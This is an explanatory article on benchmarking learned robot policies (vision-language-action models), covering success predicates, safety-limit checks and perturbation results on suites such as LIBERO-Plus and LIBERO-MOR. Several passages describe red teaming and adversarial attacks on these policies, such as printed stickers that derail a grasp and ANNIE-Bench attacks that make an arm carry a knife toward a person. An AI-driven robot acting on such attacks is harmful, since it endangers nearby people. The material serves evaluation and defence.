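# Safety, robustness and adversarial evaluation of robot manipulation and navigation policies

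## What a robot policy benchmark measures

Robots that handle objects or navigate buildings increasingly run on learned programs. These programs work out the robot's movements from camera images, usually after training on recordings of people steering a robot through similar tasks, whereas older industrial arms repeat movements that an engineer wrote in advance. Researchers compare learned programs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, usually a count of how often the robot completes the task. Evaluations of safety, robustness and resistance to attack cover what that count leaves out, such as whether the robot still works in a kitchen that looks different, what a determined tester or a saboteur can make it do, and what it breaks while completing a task.

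### From instruction to score

A *policy* is the learned program that, at each step, takes in an observation and outputs an action. The observation consists of camera images and often the positions of the robot's joints and gripper. An action might be a small displacement of the hand. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the name to RT-2, whose developers wrote robot actions as text tokens and trained a vision-language model on robot recordings and web data together. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it generates the control commands itself, which excludes systems where a language model only chooses among ready-made skills.

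*When Does Language Matter?* (2026) puts the arrangement in one line:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $l$ the instruction, $\theta$ the trained parameters of the policy $\pi$, and $a_t$ the resulting action. The instruction stays fixed while the observation changes with every movement, so a clumsy early move alters every later observation. *MANGO* (2026) describes a common variant in which the model outputs a chunk of several actions, and the robot's ordinary control system computes the joint movements that bring the hand to each specified position. Chunks help a model that runs only a few times a second move an arm smoothly.

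*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes the complete file for one simulated task, which is to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl in it. The file lists a table, a cabinet, a bowl and a plate, and specifies the small areas of the table where the bowl and the plate start. The policy trained on 50 recordings of human operators steering an arm through the task. For the test, the simulator sets out the scene and renders the camera images. The policy turns the images and the instruction into an action. The simulator then moves the arm, computes what the arm pushed or gripped, and renders the next images. This loop repeats for at most 600 steps, and one such attempt is called a *rollout*.

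Whether the rollout counts as a success depends on the *success predicate*, an automatic yes-or-no check on the state of the scene. For this task it is

$$\text{Open}(\text{top drawer}) \land \text{In}(\text{bowl}, \text{top drawer})$$

Once both halves of the predicate are true, the simulation stops and the rollout counts as a success. If the steps run out first, it counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues ran 20 rollouts per task. The *success rate* is the share that succeeded, so a single rollout that succeeds by chance adds five percentage points.

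In this LIBERO task, the robot must open a drawer, and the success predicate does not include the plate in the scene. An arm that knocks the plate to the floor on the way to the drawer still succeeds, as does one that pulls the drawer open far too hard. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study how robots learn new tasks without losing old ones, so these omissions are not flaws in the benchmark. But readers are mistaken if they take the resulting score as evidence that a robot is fit to work in a kitchen.

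### The main capability benchmarks, and why they run in simulation

LIBERO contains 130 tasks in four suites. Three small suites vary the layout, the object and the goal respectively, and a large one mixes them. CALVIN (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) puts a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and coloured blocks, and gives it chains of five instructions drawn from 34 tasks. It checks completion by comparing the state of the desk before and after. RLBench (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) has 100 hand-designed tasks and gives a reward only when a task is completed. For example, taking the lid off a saucepan counts once a simulated proximity sensor detects the lid while the gripper holds it.

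*RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) covers whole kitchens. It started with 100 tasks in 120 scenes, and *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 365 tasks and 2,500 training scenes. Policies still have room to improve on task completion alone. In the newer results, the best of four policies, each trained on 300 of the tasks, succeeded in 43.0% of attempts at single-skill tasks and in 4.4% of attempts at multi-step tasks absent from its training data.

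*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) tests navigation by placing a virtual robot at a random spot in a building and having it travel to given coordinates without a map. If the robot moves into a wall, it stops short or slides along it.

All five benchmarks use task completion as their headline number, usually weighted in navigation by how short the path was. A *capability-only suite* is a benchmark that reports completion but no separate result for robustness or safety. CALVIN is a slightly borderline case, because its hardest setting trains policies on three desks and tests them on a fourth with different textures and rearranged fixtures, which partly tests robustness. Damage does not lower the headline score in any of the five if the task is still completed.

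All five also run in simulation, mostly for practical reasons. Savva and colleagues note that training on real robots is slow, expensive, dangerous while the robot is still unskilled, hard to steer into rare situations, and hard to reproduce across laboratories. Almost all of this applies to testing too. Scoring is also easier in simulation. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a predicate can check for success automatically, whereas a physical test normally needs a person to watch and judge the result.

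Testing in simulation sacrifices some realism. James and colleagues accepted the risk that methods developed in simulation would do worse on real hardware. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps in how simulators represent contact between objects, errors in the robot's movements and noise in its perception, and it pairs 42 simulated tasks with 18 physical ones for that reason. Simulation makes large tests of harm feasible because a simulated robot can break objects without doing real damage. But most of the harm that a robot arm can do comes through contact, which simulators capture incompletely.

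### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate alone leaves out a lot, even about task completion. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) call it the dominant metric in the field and complain that papers commonly report it with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions, the success criteria or how the robot failed. They illustrate the problem with runs on real robot arms.

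Two policies for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and 11 of 17 (65%). A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior on each success probability gave an 11% chance that the second policy was better. With ten times as many runs at the same percentages, that chance would be close to zero, so a success percentage is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

Starting conditions can matter more than the choice of policy. In a shirt-folding test with five starting arrangements, both policies succeeded every time from three of them and mostly failed from a fourth. A laboratory that happened to give one policy the easy arrangements would have wrongly concluded that it was the better policy. A later reorganisation of the laboratory became an unplanned robustness test. One policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of those arrangements before the change,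 and it succeeded in 0 of 8 from the same four afterwards.

Success criteria can be imprecise. Three of the paper's authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup in the air, then set the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

The example closest to LIBERO's bowl is a task in which the robot had to place an energy bar on a wooden tray. One policy succeeded 13 times out of 20 and the other 14 times, so their success rates were nearly the same. But six of the first policy's seven failures were missed grasps or dropped bars, while the second grasped the bar in all 20 runs and, when it failed, moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Anyone building a larger system around one of these policies would need to know which kind of failure to expect.

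Kress-Gazit and colleagues also state that collisions with other items did not count as failures in the energy-bar test. Reporting task completion more fully therefore does not show whether the robot caused harm. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *Where Robotic Manipulation Meets Structured and Scalable Evaluation*, log collisions and slips of a grasped object as well as success, because two policies with equal success rates can move very differently, one fluently and one erratically.

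### Four kinds of test

Four kinds of test go beyond the success rate under normal conditions. Each is defined by who chooses the conditions and whether the score counts completion or harm.

A *perturbation test* varies conditions such as lighting or camera position over a range chosen without looking at where the particular policy fails. In *red teaming*, the tester tries realistic conditions, watches the results and moves towards conditions where the policy fails or does harm. An *adversarial attack* assumes an opponent who optimises an input or an object to make the policy fail or misbehave. It comes with a *threat model*, which states what the opponent knows, can touch and wants. The result means little unless readers know, for example, whether the opponent had the policy's internal parameters or could only place printed patterns in the scene.

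A *safety-limit check* answers the question about scoring. It records whether the robot stayed within limits on such things as force, distance or tilt for the whole rollout, however the conditions came about. It can therefore run on top of any of the other tests, and the four names overlap:

| Who chooses the conditions | The score counts completion | The score counts harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Perturbation test: does the bowl still reach the drawer? | Safety-limit check: does the arm hit the plate on the way? |
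| A searcher | Red teaming for task failure | Red teaming for harm, with a safety-limit check as the detector |
| An opponent | Attack that makes the task fail | Attack that makes the robot move dangerously |

Suppose a policy reaches for a sticker on the table instead of the bowl whenever the sticker is in view. If a tester scattered stickers at random and this one happened to land there, the rollout is part of a perturbation test, and the share of rollouts that fail estimates how often stickers of that sort would cause trouble. If a tester tried several hundred ordinary stickers and kept the one that made the policy fail, this is red teaming. It shows that at least one ordinary sticker causes the failure, but the failure rate with that sticker doesn't measure how common such stickers are, because the tester picked it for failing. If an attacker computed a pattern to make this policy fail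 and printed it as the sticker, this is an adversarial attack, and the result matters in places where somebody has a motive to attack and can get to the table.

All of these rollouts could look identical on video. They differ in how the sticker got there, so a reader cannot classify a test from the footage or the size of the drop in success rate, and the paper has to state the selection procedure. A test still seems best classed as an attack if a tester with no hostile intent computes the pattern by an attacker's methods, because such a pattern is very unlikely to appear on a table without an opponent. An attacker could also buy the ordinary sticker that the red team found, so the red-team result also counts as an attack, one that requires only that the opponent can buy the sticker and spend a minute alone at the table.

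The choice of score matters just as much, because task completion does not measure damage or dangerous movement. If the sticker makes the arm stop or lunge across the table, completion is zero in both cases, though only the lunge could break something. If the arm delivers the bowl but drags the plate off the edge, the completion score does not drop.

### Safety against robustness

A robot is safe if it does no harm and robust if it keeps its performance when conditions change. The natural measure of robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones. A robot that never moves passes every limit on force and distance, but it is useless, and its robustness is undefined because both success rates are zero. Even its safety depends on the job, since standing still may cause harm if the instruction was to turn off a burner. Another robot might put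 the bowl in the drawer every time, in any light and from any starting position, but also knock the plate off the table every time. It would be perfectly robust by this measure but unsafe.

Milder versions of both appear in real data. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied two leading policies on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household chores that gives partial credit for each sub-goal met at the end. In one example, the robot put three appliances into a cabinet but dropped one of them, a mixer, along the way and left the cabinet open. Scoring by the final state gives 0.75. When they withdrew credit for the mishandled mixer, the score fell to 0.50. They count consequences such as dropped or tipped objects rather than every contact, since a robot can press on a mattress to reach something without doing any harm.

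A robot can also commit few safety violations because it fails at its task. Averaged over 20 chores, the better of the two policies tested by Rasouli and colleagues earned about a quarter of the available sub-goal credit, and they point out that a robot that cannot grasp an object or reach the right spot has little opportunity to break anything. Its count of violations could well rise as it becomes more capable. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found the same effect with a rule that the arm must stay clear of the table while pushing a bowl. Rollouts in which the arm missed the bowl satisfied the rule automatically, and by the widest margins.

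In the pancake-serving test, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in only 4 of 23, but neither collided with anything. A third policy succeeded in 11 of 17 attempts and collided twice. Ranking by collisions alone would therefore tie the first two policies for first place.

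## Which benchmarks test safety, and how to tell

Most papers that introduce a robot policy don't report anything comparable to the collision counts from the pancake test. In one large survey, only 3.4% of them documented any safety or compliance property. But that figure covers papers about models, not benchmarks. Much of the evidence on whether benchmarks test safety comes from tables in which developers compare their new suite with its rivals, and this evidence is much weaker than the survey.

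### How often papers about policies document safety

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assesses whether learned policies are ready for factory work. It covers 324 models that can manipulate objects, with the last database search run in October 2025, and checks the paper behind each model against 149 criteria in eleven groups. Eleven papers (3.4%) met at least one safety and compliance criterion, while 75.3% met at least one benchmarking and evaluation criterion. The published scores imply that there were 18 safety criteria and 13 benchmarking criteria, so papers had more chances to meet a safety criterion.

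The average paper met 9.9% of the benchmarking criteria and 0.3% of the safety criteria. Sirius-Fleet met the most safety criteria, with four of the 18 (22%). The system predicts when an action will lead to an abnormal state and lets a human expert step in.

The survey required 48,276 separate judgements, too many to make by hand, so Kube and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.1. They gave it one paper and one criterion at a time, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers could not influence the new one. It had to answer yes or no, with quotations from the paper and a short rationale. They told it to answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes.

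An expert coded three of the papers independently, which gave 447 decisions to compare. The expert answered yes 31 times and GPT-5.1 answered yes 32 times, and the reported error rates imply that they agreed on 24 of these. GPT-5.1 therefore missed 7 of the expert's 31 (22.6%) and credited 8 criteria that the expert had rejected (1.9% of the expert's noes). The two agreed on 96.6% of all decisions, which sounds better than it is, because a coder who answered no every time would have agreed with the expert on 93%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

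$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.966 - 0.869}{1 - 0.869} \approx 0.74$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two coders would reach by chance if each kept their number of yeses but assigned them at random. A value of zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement, so the reported 0.744 is fairly good.

The expert and GPT-5.1 can still disagree on individual criteria when their totals are similar. For the policy π0, the expert marked four criteria as fulfilled and GPT-5.1 marked three, but the reported overlap implies that only one was the same. Some disagreements were reasonable. OpenVLA, an openly released VLA, needs 10 to 150 demonstrations to learn a new task. GPT-5.1 counted this as learning from few examples, while the expert thought 150 was too many for a factory. Kube and colleagues advise readers to rely on patterns across the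 set of papers and to treat verdicts on single criteria as indicative.

The expert check provides very little evidence about safety in particular, because the expert found only one fulfilled safety criterion across all three papers. If GPT-5.1 missed safety criteria at the same 22.6% rate, the true share of papers would be about 4.4%, and even a miss rate of one half would leave it under 7%. GPT-5.1 may also have wrongly answered yes to some safety questions. It answered yes to only about 17 in the whole survey, so a few such errors would noticeably shrink the group of 11 papers and make the low share even lower.

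Kube and colleagues did not code the 77 papers they gathered on datasets, simulators and benchmarks, so their figure is not a share of benchmarks. They also set aside 17 models built for navigation, drones, surgery and other special uses, so the survey gives no figure for navigation. Most of the criteria concern properties of the model, so a paper could presumably meet a safety criterion by describing a protective mechanism without measuring how often the robot did harm.

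In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) drew up a report card for papers that move a policy from one robot to another. One line is for counts of stops, unsafe contacts, human interventions and recoveries. When they tried to fill in the card for nine groups of methods, they could not identify these counts in the main papers or public supplements for seven groups. The entries for the other two contain no counts either, and note only that contact and recovery are still unsolved or lie outside the model. By comparison, they lacked enough detail on setup and calibration for three groups.

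The nine groups were picked as illustrations and are not a sample of the field, but they include OpenVLA, Octo and π0, which are some of the best-known policies. The missing counts also make the reported success rates harder to interpret. If a person stopped the arm before each collision, a reader who sees only the success rate cannot tell whether the policy or the person prevented damage to the table.

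In the same paper, three researchers sorted 21 method groups by the stage at which most of the work remains when a policy moves to a new robot, and none of the groups ended up under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues take this as a sign that safe stopping and recovery are not yet a central research target. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group could go under only one stage and safety was the last of four. A method that still had trouble holding a cup would probably have gone under an earlier stage whatever its safety record. The sorting was also difficult, as all three researchers agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21 groups (a kappa of 0.33).

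### What the comparison tables show

Papers that introduce a benchmark often include a table comparing it with rival benchmarks. *ANNIE* by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduces ANNIE-Bench, a set of nine simulated scenes for testing whether an attacker can make a robot arm break safety rules. Its table lists seven benchmarks and has a single column, headed "Safety Relevant". The answer is no for the navigation platforms AI2-THOR and Habitat and for CALVIN, RLBench and LIBERO, and yes for SafeAgentBench and ANNIE-Bench. SafeAgentBench tests how an agent plans, not how an arm moves, so ANNIE-Bench appears as the only safety-relevant manipulation benchmark in the table.

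*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven benchmarks on more features. In its comparison, RLBench, CALVIN, LIBERO and RoboCasa have none of the features. RoboTwin 2.0 and LIBERO-PRO only change what the policy sees. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-X do that and also have adjustable task definitions. SafeLIBERO has adjustable tasks and tests physical safety, but makes no visual changes. VLA-Arena has all three of these features and moving objects. The paper's own suite, LIBERO-Safety, has every feature, and is the only one that covers semantic safety (recognising from meaning and context that an instruction or situation is dangerous) and working close to people. In total, six of the eleven benchmarks change what the policy sees, and three test physical safety.

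*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a different list of twelve entries, all concerned with safety, on three criteria: whether a method can score an existing benchmark's rollouts without changing the tasks, whether it grades the severity of violations, and whether its thresholds are public. SafeVLA-Bench gets a yes on all three. So does ROVER, which does not cover manipulation, though according to a footnote its severity scores are not comparable across rules. OopsieVerse, which simulates damage to objects, grades severity and publishes its thresholds, but its developers set the damage parameters by hand for each object. SafeManip can score existing tasks, ManiGuard publishes thresholds, and ForesightSafety-VLA grades severity. None of the other six gets a yes. LIBERO-Safety has three crosses, while SafeVLA, VLA-Arena, VLSA/AEGIS, HazardArena and SoftVTBench have only crosses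 and dashes.

The share of benchmarks that test safety is two of seven, three of eleven or twelve of twelve, depending on the table, because each team chose its own list. Excluding SafeVLA-Bench and LIBERO-Safety themselves, the SafeVLA-Bench table has ten entries. Only two of them, VLA-Arena and SafeLIBERO (on which VLSA/AEGIS runs), have a counterpart in the LIBERO-Safety table. Neither table includes ANNIE-Bench. Timing may explain these omissions, since many of these suites appeared within months of each other.

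The choice of columns matters at least as much. LIBERO-Safety has a tick for every feature in its own developers' table and a cross for every feature in the SafeVLA-Bench table. The tables could both be accurate, because the first covers moving obstacles and human hands and the second covers severity scores and thresholds. Such tables are meant to show what a new suite adds, so their compilers have good reason to pick features that earlier suites lack. That is a fair way to explain a contribution, but it makes the tables weak evidence about the field.

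Cui and colleagues' tick for VLA-Arena on physical safety is probably sound, because crediting a rival benchmark goes against their interest. The crosses for LIBERO and RLBench are also credible, because two teams assigned them separately and both benchmarks' success predicates check only whether the robot completed the task.

Four other entries turn out to be less simple when compared with the papers themselves.

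- Fan and colleagues record that LIBERO-Safety does not publish its thresholds. This is fair for force, since the definition of the force limit uses a symbol, $F_{\max}$, with no number beside it. But LIBERO-Safety also forbids contact between the arm and certain objects, and that limit needs no number, because any contact at all is a violation.
- Cui and colleagues give LIBERO-Safety a tick for semantic safety. They tested it by showing a still image and an instruction to two models that reason about scenes, and asking whether the instruction was safe to carry out. No robot moved, so this tick stands for a different kind of test from the one for physical safety.
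- They also give CALVIN a cross for changing what the policy sees, although CALVIN's hardest setting moves the policy to a desk with different textures.
- VLA-Arena gets a cross for severity in the SafeVLA-Bench table, but the text of the same paper says that VLA-Arena adds up a cost along the trajectory. Whether this measures severity depends on whether a hard knock adds more cost than a light one.

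None of these entries is plainly wrong, but a reader who looked only at the ticks would partly misunderstand all three benchmarks. The table in *SafeVLA-Bench* is also based on public descriptions. Six of its twelve entries on thresholds are dashes, which mean "unspecified", so the thresholds may still exist.

### A procedure for classifying a suite

Checking a benchmark's own paper is usually quicker and safer. The following procedure combines distinctions that these papers draw and is not an established standard.

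1. Search the paper for *collision*, *contact*, *force*, *damage*, *violation*, *constraint*, *cost*, *unsafe*, *hazard*, *refusal* and *intervention*, and then for *perturbation*, *robustness*, *adversarial*, *attack* and *red team*. Keep only the hits in the definitions of scores and in the results. Introductions mention safety freely, whatever the benchmark measures.
2. Work out who chose the test conditions: nobody, a searcher or an opponent. Conditions that the designers fixed in advance count as "nobody".
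3. Read the definition of every score, including the success rate, and note whether it counts completion, harm or both.
4. Check whether harm has a number of its own, from the same rollouts as the success rate.
5. Look for the safety limits as numbers with units, and for where the numbers come from.

A benchmark suite tests safety if breaking a limit on harm changes at least one number it reports. A suite that scores only task completion tests only capability under ordinary conditions, and robustness if it varies those conditions. The most informative suites report the safety number separately from task completion, so readers can compare the two.

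Measuring success and safety on the same rollouts matters because the most worrying outcome is often a robot that completes the task but does damage on the way. If a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts and stays within every limit in 80%, the share that succeeds unsafely could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how many of the unsafe rollouts also failed. If the two percentages came from different tasks, this share couldn't be estimated from them at all. Finding the exact share requires counting the rollouts that both succeed and break a limit. It is usually called the *success-but-unsafe rate*.

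Published limits matter because the safety rate depends on them. A laboratory that keeps its force limit private could choose one that its own policy happens to meet, and nobody else could repeat the test. To avoid this, Fan and colleagues take each threshold from a safety standard, a hardware limit, another physical reference or an earlier benchmark, and never from the behaviour of the policies they test. Their contact limit of 200 newtons comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. They say that their thresholds do not certify that any robot is safe.

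Here is the procedure applied to eleven suites:

| Suite | Who chose the conditions | What the scores count | Harm reported separately, same rollouts | Limits published | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Nobody | Completion | No | No limits | Capability-only |
| RoboCasa365 | Nobody | Completion | No | No limits | Capability-only |
| Habitat | Nobody | Completion, weighted by path length | No | No limits | Capability-only |
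| CALVIN | Nobody; one setting has an unfamiliar desk | Completion | No | No limits | Capability-only, with some robustness |
| LIBERO-Plus | Nobody; varied | Completion | No | No limits | Robustness |
| ManiSkill-HAB | Nobody | Completion, with a ceiling on collision force | Depends on how the ceiling is used | One ceiling | Partly safety |
| LIBERO-Safety | Nobody; varied | Completion without any violation; collisions | Partly | Contact yes, force no | Safety and robustness |
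| VLA-Arena | Nobody; varied | Completion; accumulated cost of violations | Yes, in its safety suites | Unspecified | Safety and robustness |
| SafeManip | Nobody | Completion; pass or fail on safety rules | Yes | No | Safety |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Nobody | Completion; violations and their severity | Yes | Yes | Safety |
| ANNIE-Bench | An opponent | Broken safety rules; change in task success | Yes | Symbols in the definitions | Safety under attack |

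The entries for ManiSkill-HAB, VLA-Arena and SafeManip are based on descriptions by Fan and colleagues, and the LIBERO-Plus entry is based on the table by Cui and colleagues, so any mistakes in those sources carry over. The selection favours awkward cases, so the number of safety suites in it does not indicate how common they are.

ManiSkill-HAB, a household manipulation benchmark, has a safety limit but is not a safety benchmark. Fan and colleagues call its collision-force ceiling coarse and treat it as a partial exception to the rule that leaderboards don't measure what happens during a task. The ceiling would catch an arm that slams into a cupboard but not one that gently pushes a plate off the table. If exceeding the ceiling only makes the rollout a failure, the success rate doesn't distinguish violent collisions from harmless missed grasps. ManiSkill-HAB reports safety in the same way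 as the more specialised suites, though for only one kind of harm, if its results also show how often the robot exceeded the ceiling.

LIBERO-Safety counts a rollout as successful only if the policy completes the task without breaking a safety limit. The first violation ends the rollout as a failure. Its success rates would therefore not be comparable with LIBERO's even if the tasks were the same. Cui and colleagues partly address this by also reporting how often a collision ended the rollout. In one of their hardest tests, a policy succeeded in 51.3% of rollouts and collided in 10.0%, so it failed without colliding in the other 38.7%.

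Nobody can calculate the success-but-unsafe rate, because the simulation stops at the collision and it can't be known how many of those 10.0% would have gone on to complete the task. This design is reasonable for ranking policies by safe completion. It doesn't work for estimating how much harm an ordinary success rate hides, because that requires the rollout to continue after the violation.

OopsieVerse also has a combined score, which Fan and colleagues describe as completing the task while keeping every object's health above 95 out of 100. It tracks each object's health as well, so a reader can still see how much damage the robot did.

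The names of scores can mislead. ANNIE-Bench's main result, for example, is an *attack success rate*, which in many attack papers would mean how often the attack made the robot fail at its task. Huang and colleagues instead count how often the robot broke a safety rule, such as by bringing a knife too close to a person, moving too fast or hitting something it should not touch. They report the change in task success as a supplementary number and warn against judging the attack by it, since an attack can cause harm without disrupting the task. A reader would also want the rate of broken rules without any attack, because a policy that already swings the knife too close to people would otherwise make the attack look effective.

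As usually reported, Habitat tests only capability, though this classification is also a judgement. The headline score doesn't count collisions, so a robot that scraped along every wall on a short route could score very well. The simulator already detects contact with walls, so adding a safety score based on collisions would take little work.

The same is true of RoboCasa365, and researchers have already added the score. SafeManip and SafeVLA-Bench both use RoboCasa365 tasks, and Fan and colleagues mention that another paper, OmniGuide, reported a yes-or-no collision flag alongside its RoboCasa results. The name of a benchmark therefore doesn't settle whether a paper tested safety. Two papers could report the same success rate for the same policy on the same kitchen tasks, and only one of them might also report how often the robot hit the furniture.

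## Tests under changed conditions

LIBERO tests a policy in almost the same scenes it trained in. The instruction, objects, background and success predicate stay the same, and only the starting positions shift slightly. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) argues that a policy can therefore score over 90% by repeating movements that worked in training. Perturbation tests check whether a policy can do more than repeat those movements.

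### How a perturbation test is built

To test a policy under changed conditions, the designer picks a factor, such as the camera's position, and decides how far to vary it. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three severities for each factor. For the camera, the mildest is a turn of up to 5 degrees and a shift of up to 1 centimetre, and the strongest is up to 15 degrees and 5 centimetres. In LIBERO's task of opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside, the bowl's starting position and the success predicate stay the same when the camera moves, and the policy gets no extra training. Each perturbed rollout is paired with a "clean" one, an unperturbed rollout with the same task, starting state and random seed.

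Two numbers summarise the comparison. One is the drop in success, in percentage points, and the other is the *retention ratio*, the share of its clean success that the policy keeps:

$$\Delta SR = SR_{\text{pert}} - SR_{\text{clean}}, \qquad RR = \frac{SR_{\text{pert}}}{SR_{\text{clean}}}$$

The drop in percentage points and the share of success retained can rank policies differently. In LIBERO-MOR, the policy UniVLA fell from 79.00% to 39.68%, and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA, fell from 92.50% to 48.64%. UniVLA lost fewer points (39.32 against 43.86) but kept a smaller share of its success (50.2% against 52.6%). A ratio can also make a bad policy look good, since one that falls from 10% to 9% keeps 90% of its success but still fails 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both success rates alongside the ratio.

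### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO while varying the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise and the layout of the objects. The paper's headline result, a fall in success from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, describes the weaker policies under the factors that affected them most. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose, while OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts with a moved camera.

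"Modest" is also debatable. Some of the changes move the camera only a few degrees, but others double its distance from the scene or swing it far around the table.

From these experiments, Fei and colleagues built a fixed benchmark of 10,030 task variants. The table gives success rates on it, rounded to whole percentages. The last row comes from a later test of a newer policy, ABot-M0.

| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | All variants |
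|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 14 | 6 | 59 | 85 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 54 |
| UniVLA | 2 | 46 | 70 | 69 | 81 | 21 | 32 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 10 | 39 | 71 | 77 | 94 | 50 | 70 | 56 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56 | 32 | 80 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 74 | 70 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on varied scenes | 93 | 30 | 86 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 78 | 80 |
| ABot-M0 | 66 | 61 | 84 | 95 | 94 | 90 | 79 | 80 |

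Much of OpenVLA-OFT's lead over its stripped-down version comes from its wrist camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

The retrained policy learned from more than 20,000 extra recordings with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, noise, instructions and added objects. Its success rate with a moved camera rose to 92.8%. None of the extra recordings varied the starting pose, and when that changed, the policy still succeeded in only 30.3% of rollouts. The training therefore helped mostly with the kinds of change it contained, so a high total score on LIBERO-Plus is weaker evidence of robustness if the policy trained on similar variants.

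### Whether the policies used the instruction

Further experiments suggest that some policies did well in the instruction column, where the wording changed, because they made little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on LIBERO's object suite barely changed. They then changed the instruction and the success criterion together, for example asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the rollouts they examined, the arm still went for the original object, probably because the scene alone had usually identified the task in training.

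Zhou and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a task where the arm had to put salad dressing in a basket. The arm made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx", when alphabet soup replaced the dressing, and when the dressing was missing.

Fei and colleagues' further claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely seems too strong. Rewording the instruction lowered the ten policies' scores by 25.3 points on average, and it would have made no difference if they ignored the instruction. LIBERO-MOR provides even clearer evidence. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the original instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 92.5% to 0.5%. The wording clearly affects what this policy does, but the policy seems to lack a reliable connection between the meaning of the instruction and the object that the arm picks up.

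### How far newer policies have closed the gap

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO and then ran it on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without further training. It succeeded in 96.75% of rollouts on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, so it kept about 83% of its LIBERO success rate. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the original policies before retraining, kept about 72%. ABot-M0 also failed on about a third fewer variants than OpenVLA-OFT.

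Progress is uneven. Changed lighting and backgrounds now reduce ABot-M0's success rate very little. From an unfamiliar starting pose, its success rate is nearly twice OpenVLA-OFT's, but it still fails in about 39% of rollouts. With a moved camera, it succeeded in 65.7% of rollouts, hardly more than the 65.1% that π0-Fast, a variant of π0, reached in 2025. Ma and colleagues ran each test variant once, which is enough for a stable average over thousands of variants but doesn't show whether the policy would succeed again on any particular one.

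Other recent policies have done slightly better. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, cite LIBERO-Plus averages of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. The VLANeXt figure needs some caution, because the model's developers tried many design combinations and kept what worked best on LIBERO-Plus. But the 2025 result no longer describes the best policies, at least for the changes that LIBERO-Plus contains.

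### LIBERO-MOR

A different set of changes still causes large losses. LIBERO-MOR has 22 perturbations in five groups: ten affect the camera image, four the instruction, three the robot's readings of its own position (*proprioception*), three the execution of its movements, and two the physical scene. It tests each policy on 40 tasks, applying every perturbation at three severities with five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 perturbed rollouts, compared with 200 clean ones. The seven policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean rollouts and in 39.68% to 62.68% of perturbed ones.

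Covering part of the image reduced success the most, with an average retention ratio of 32.7%, followed by errors in the reported position of the robot's hand, at 39.1%. Delayed movements badly affected all seven policies, which kept an average of 47.7% of their success, but they kept 70.2% when the robot skipped some movements altogether. Extra objects on the table had the smallest effect, with a retention ratio of 78.0%.

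Some averages conceal big differences between policies. Motion blur left 45.9% on average, but the figure for individual policies ranged from 2.3% to 68.6%.

Two policies with nearly equal clean scores show why the perturbed rate is worth having. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95.00% of clean rollouts and CogACT in 94.00%. Under perturbation, the order reversed:

$$\text{CogACT:}\quad 58.33 - 94.00 = -35.67 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{58.33}{94.00} \approx 62.1\%$$

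$$\text{AVA-VLA:}\quad 49.67 - 95.00 = -45.33 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{49.67}{95.00} \approx 52.3\%$$

The lead on the clean LIBERO test is two rollouts out of 200, which is too small to distinguish the policies. The gap under perturbation is more than 1,100 rollouts out of 13,200.

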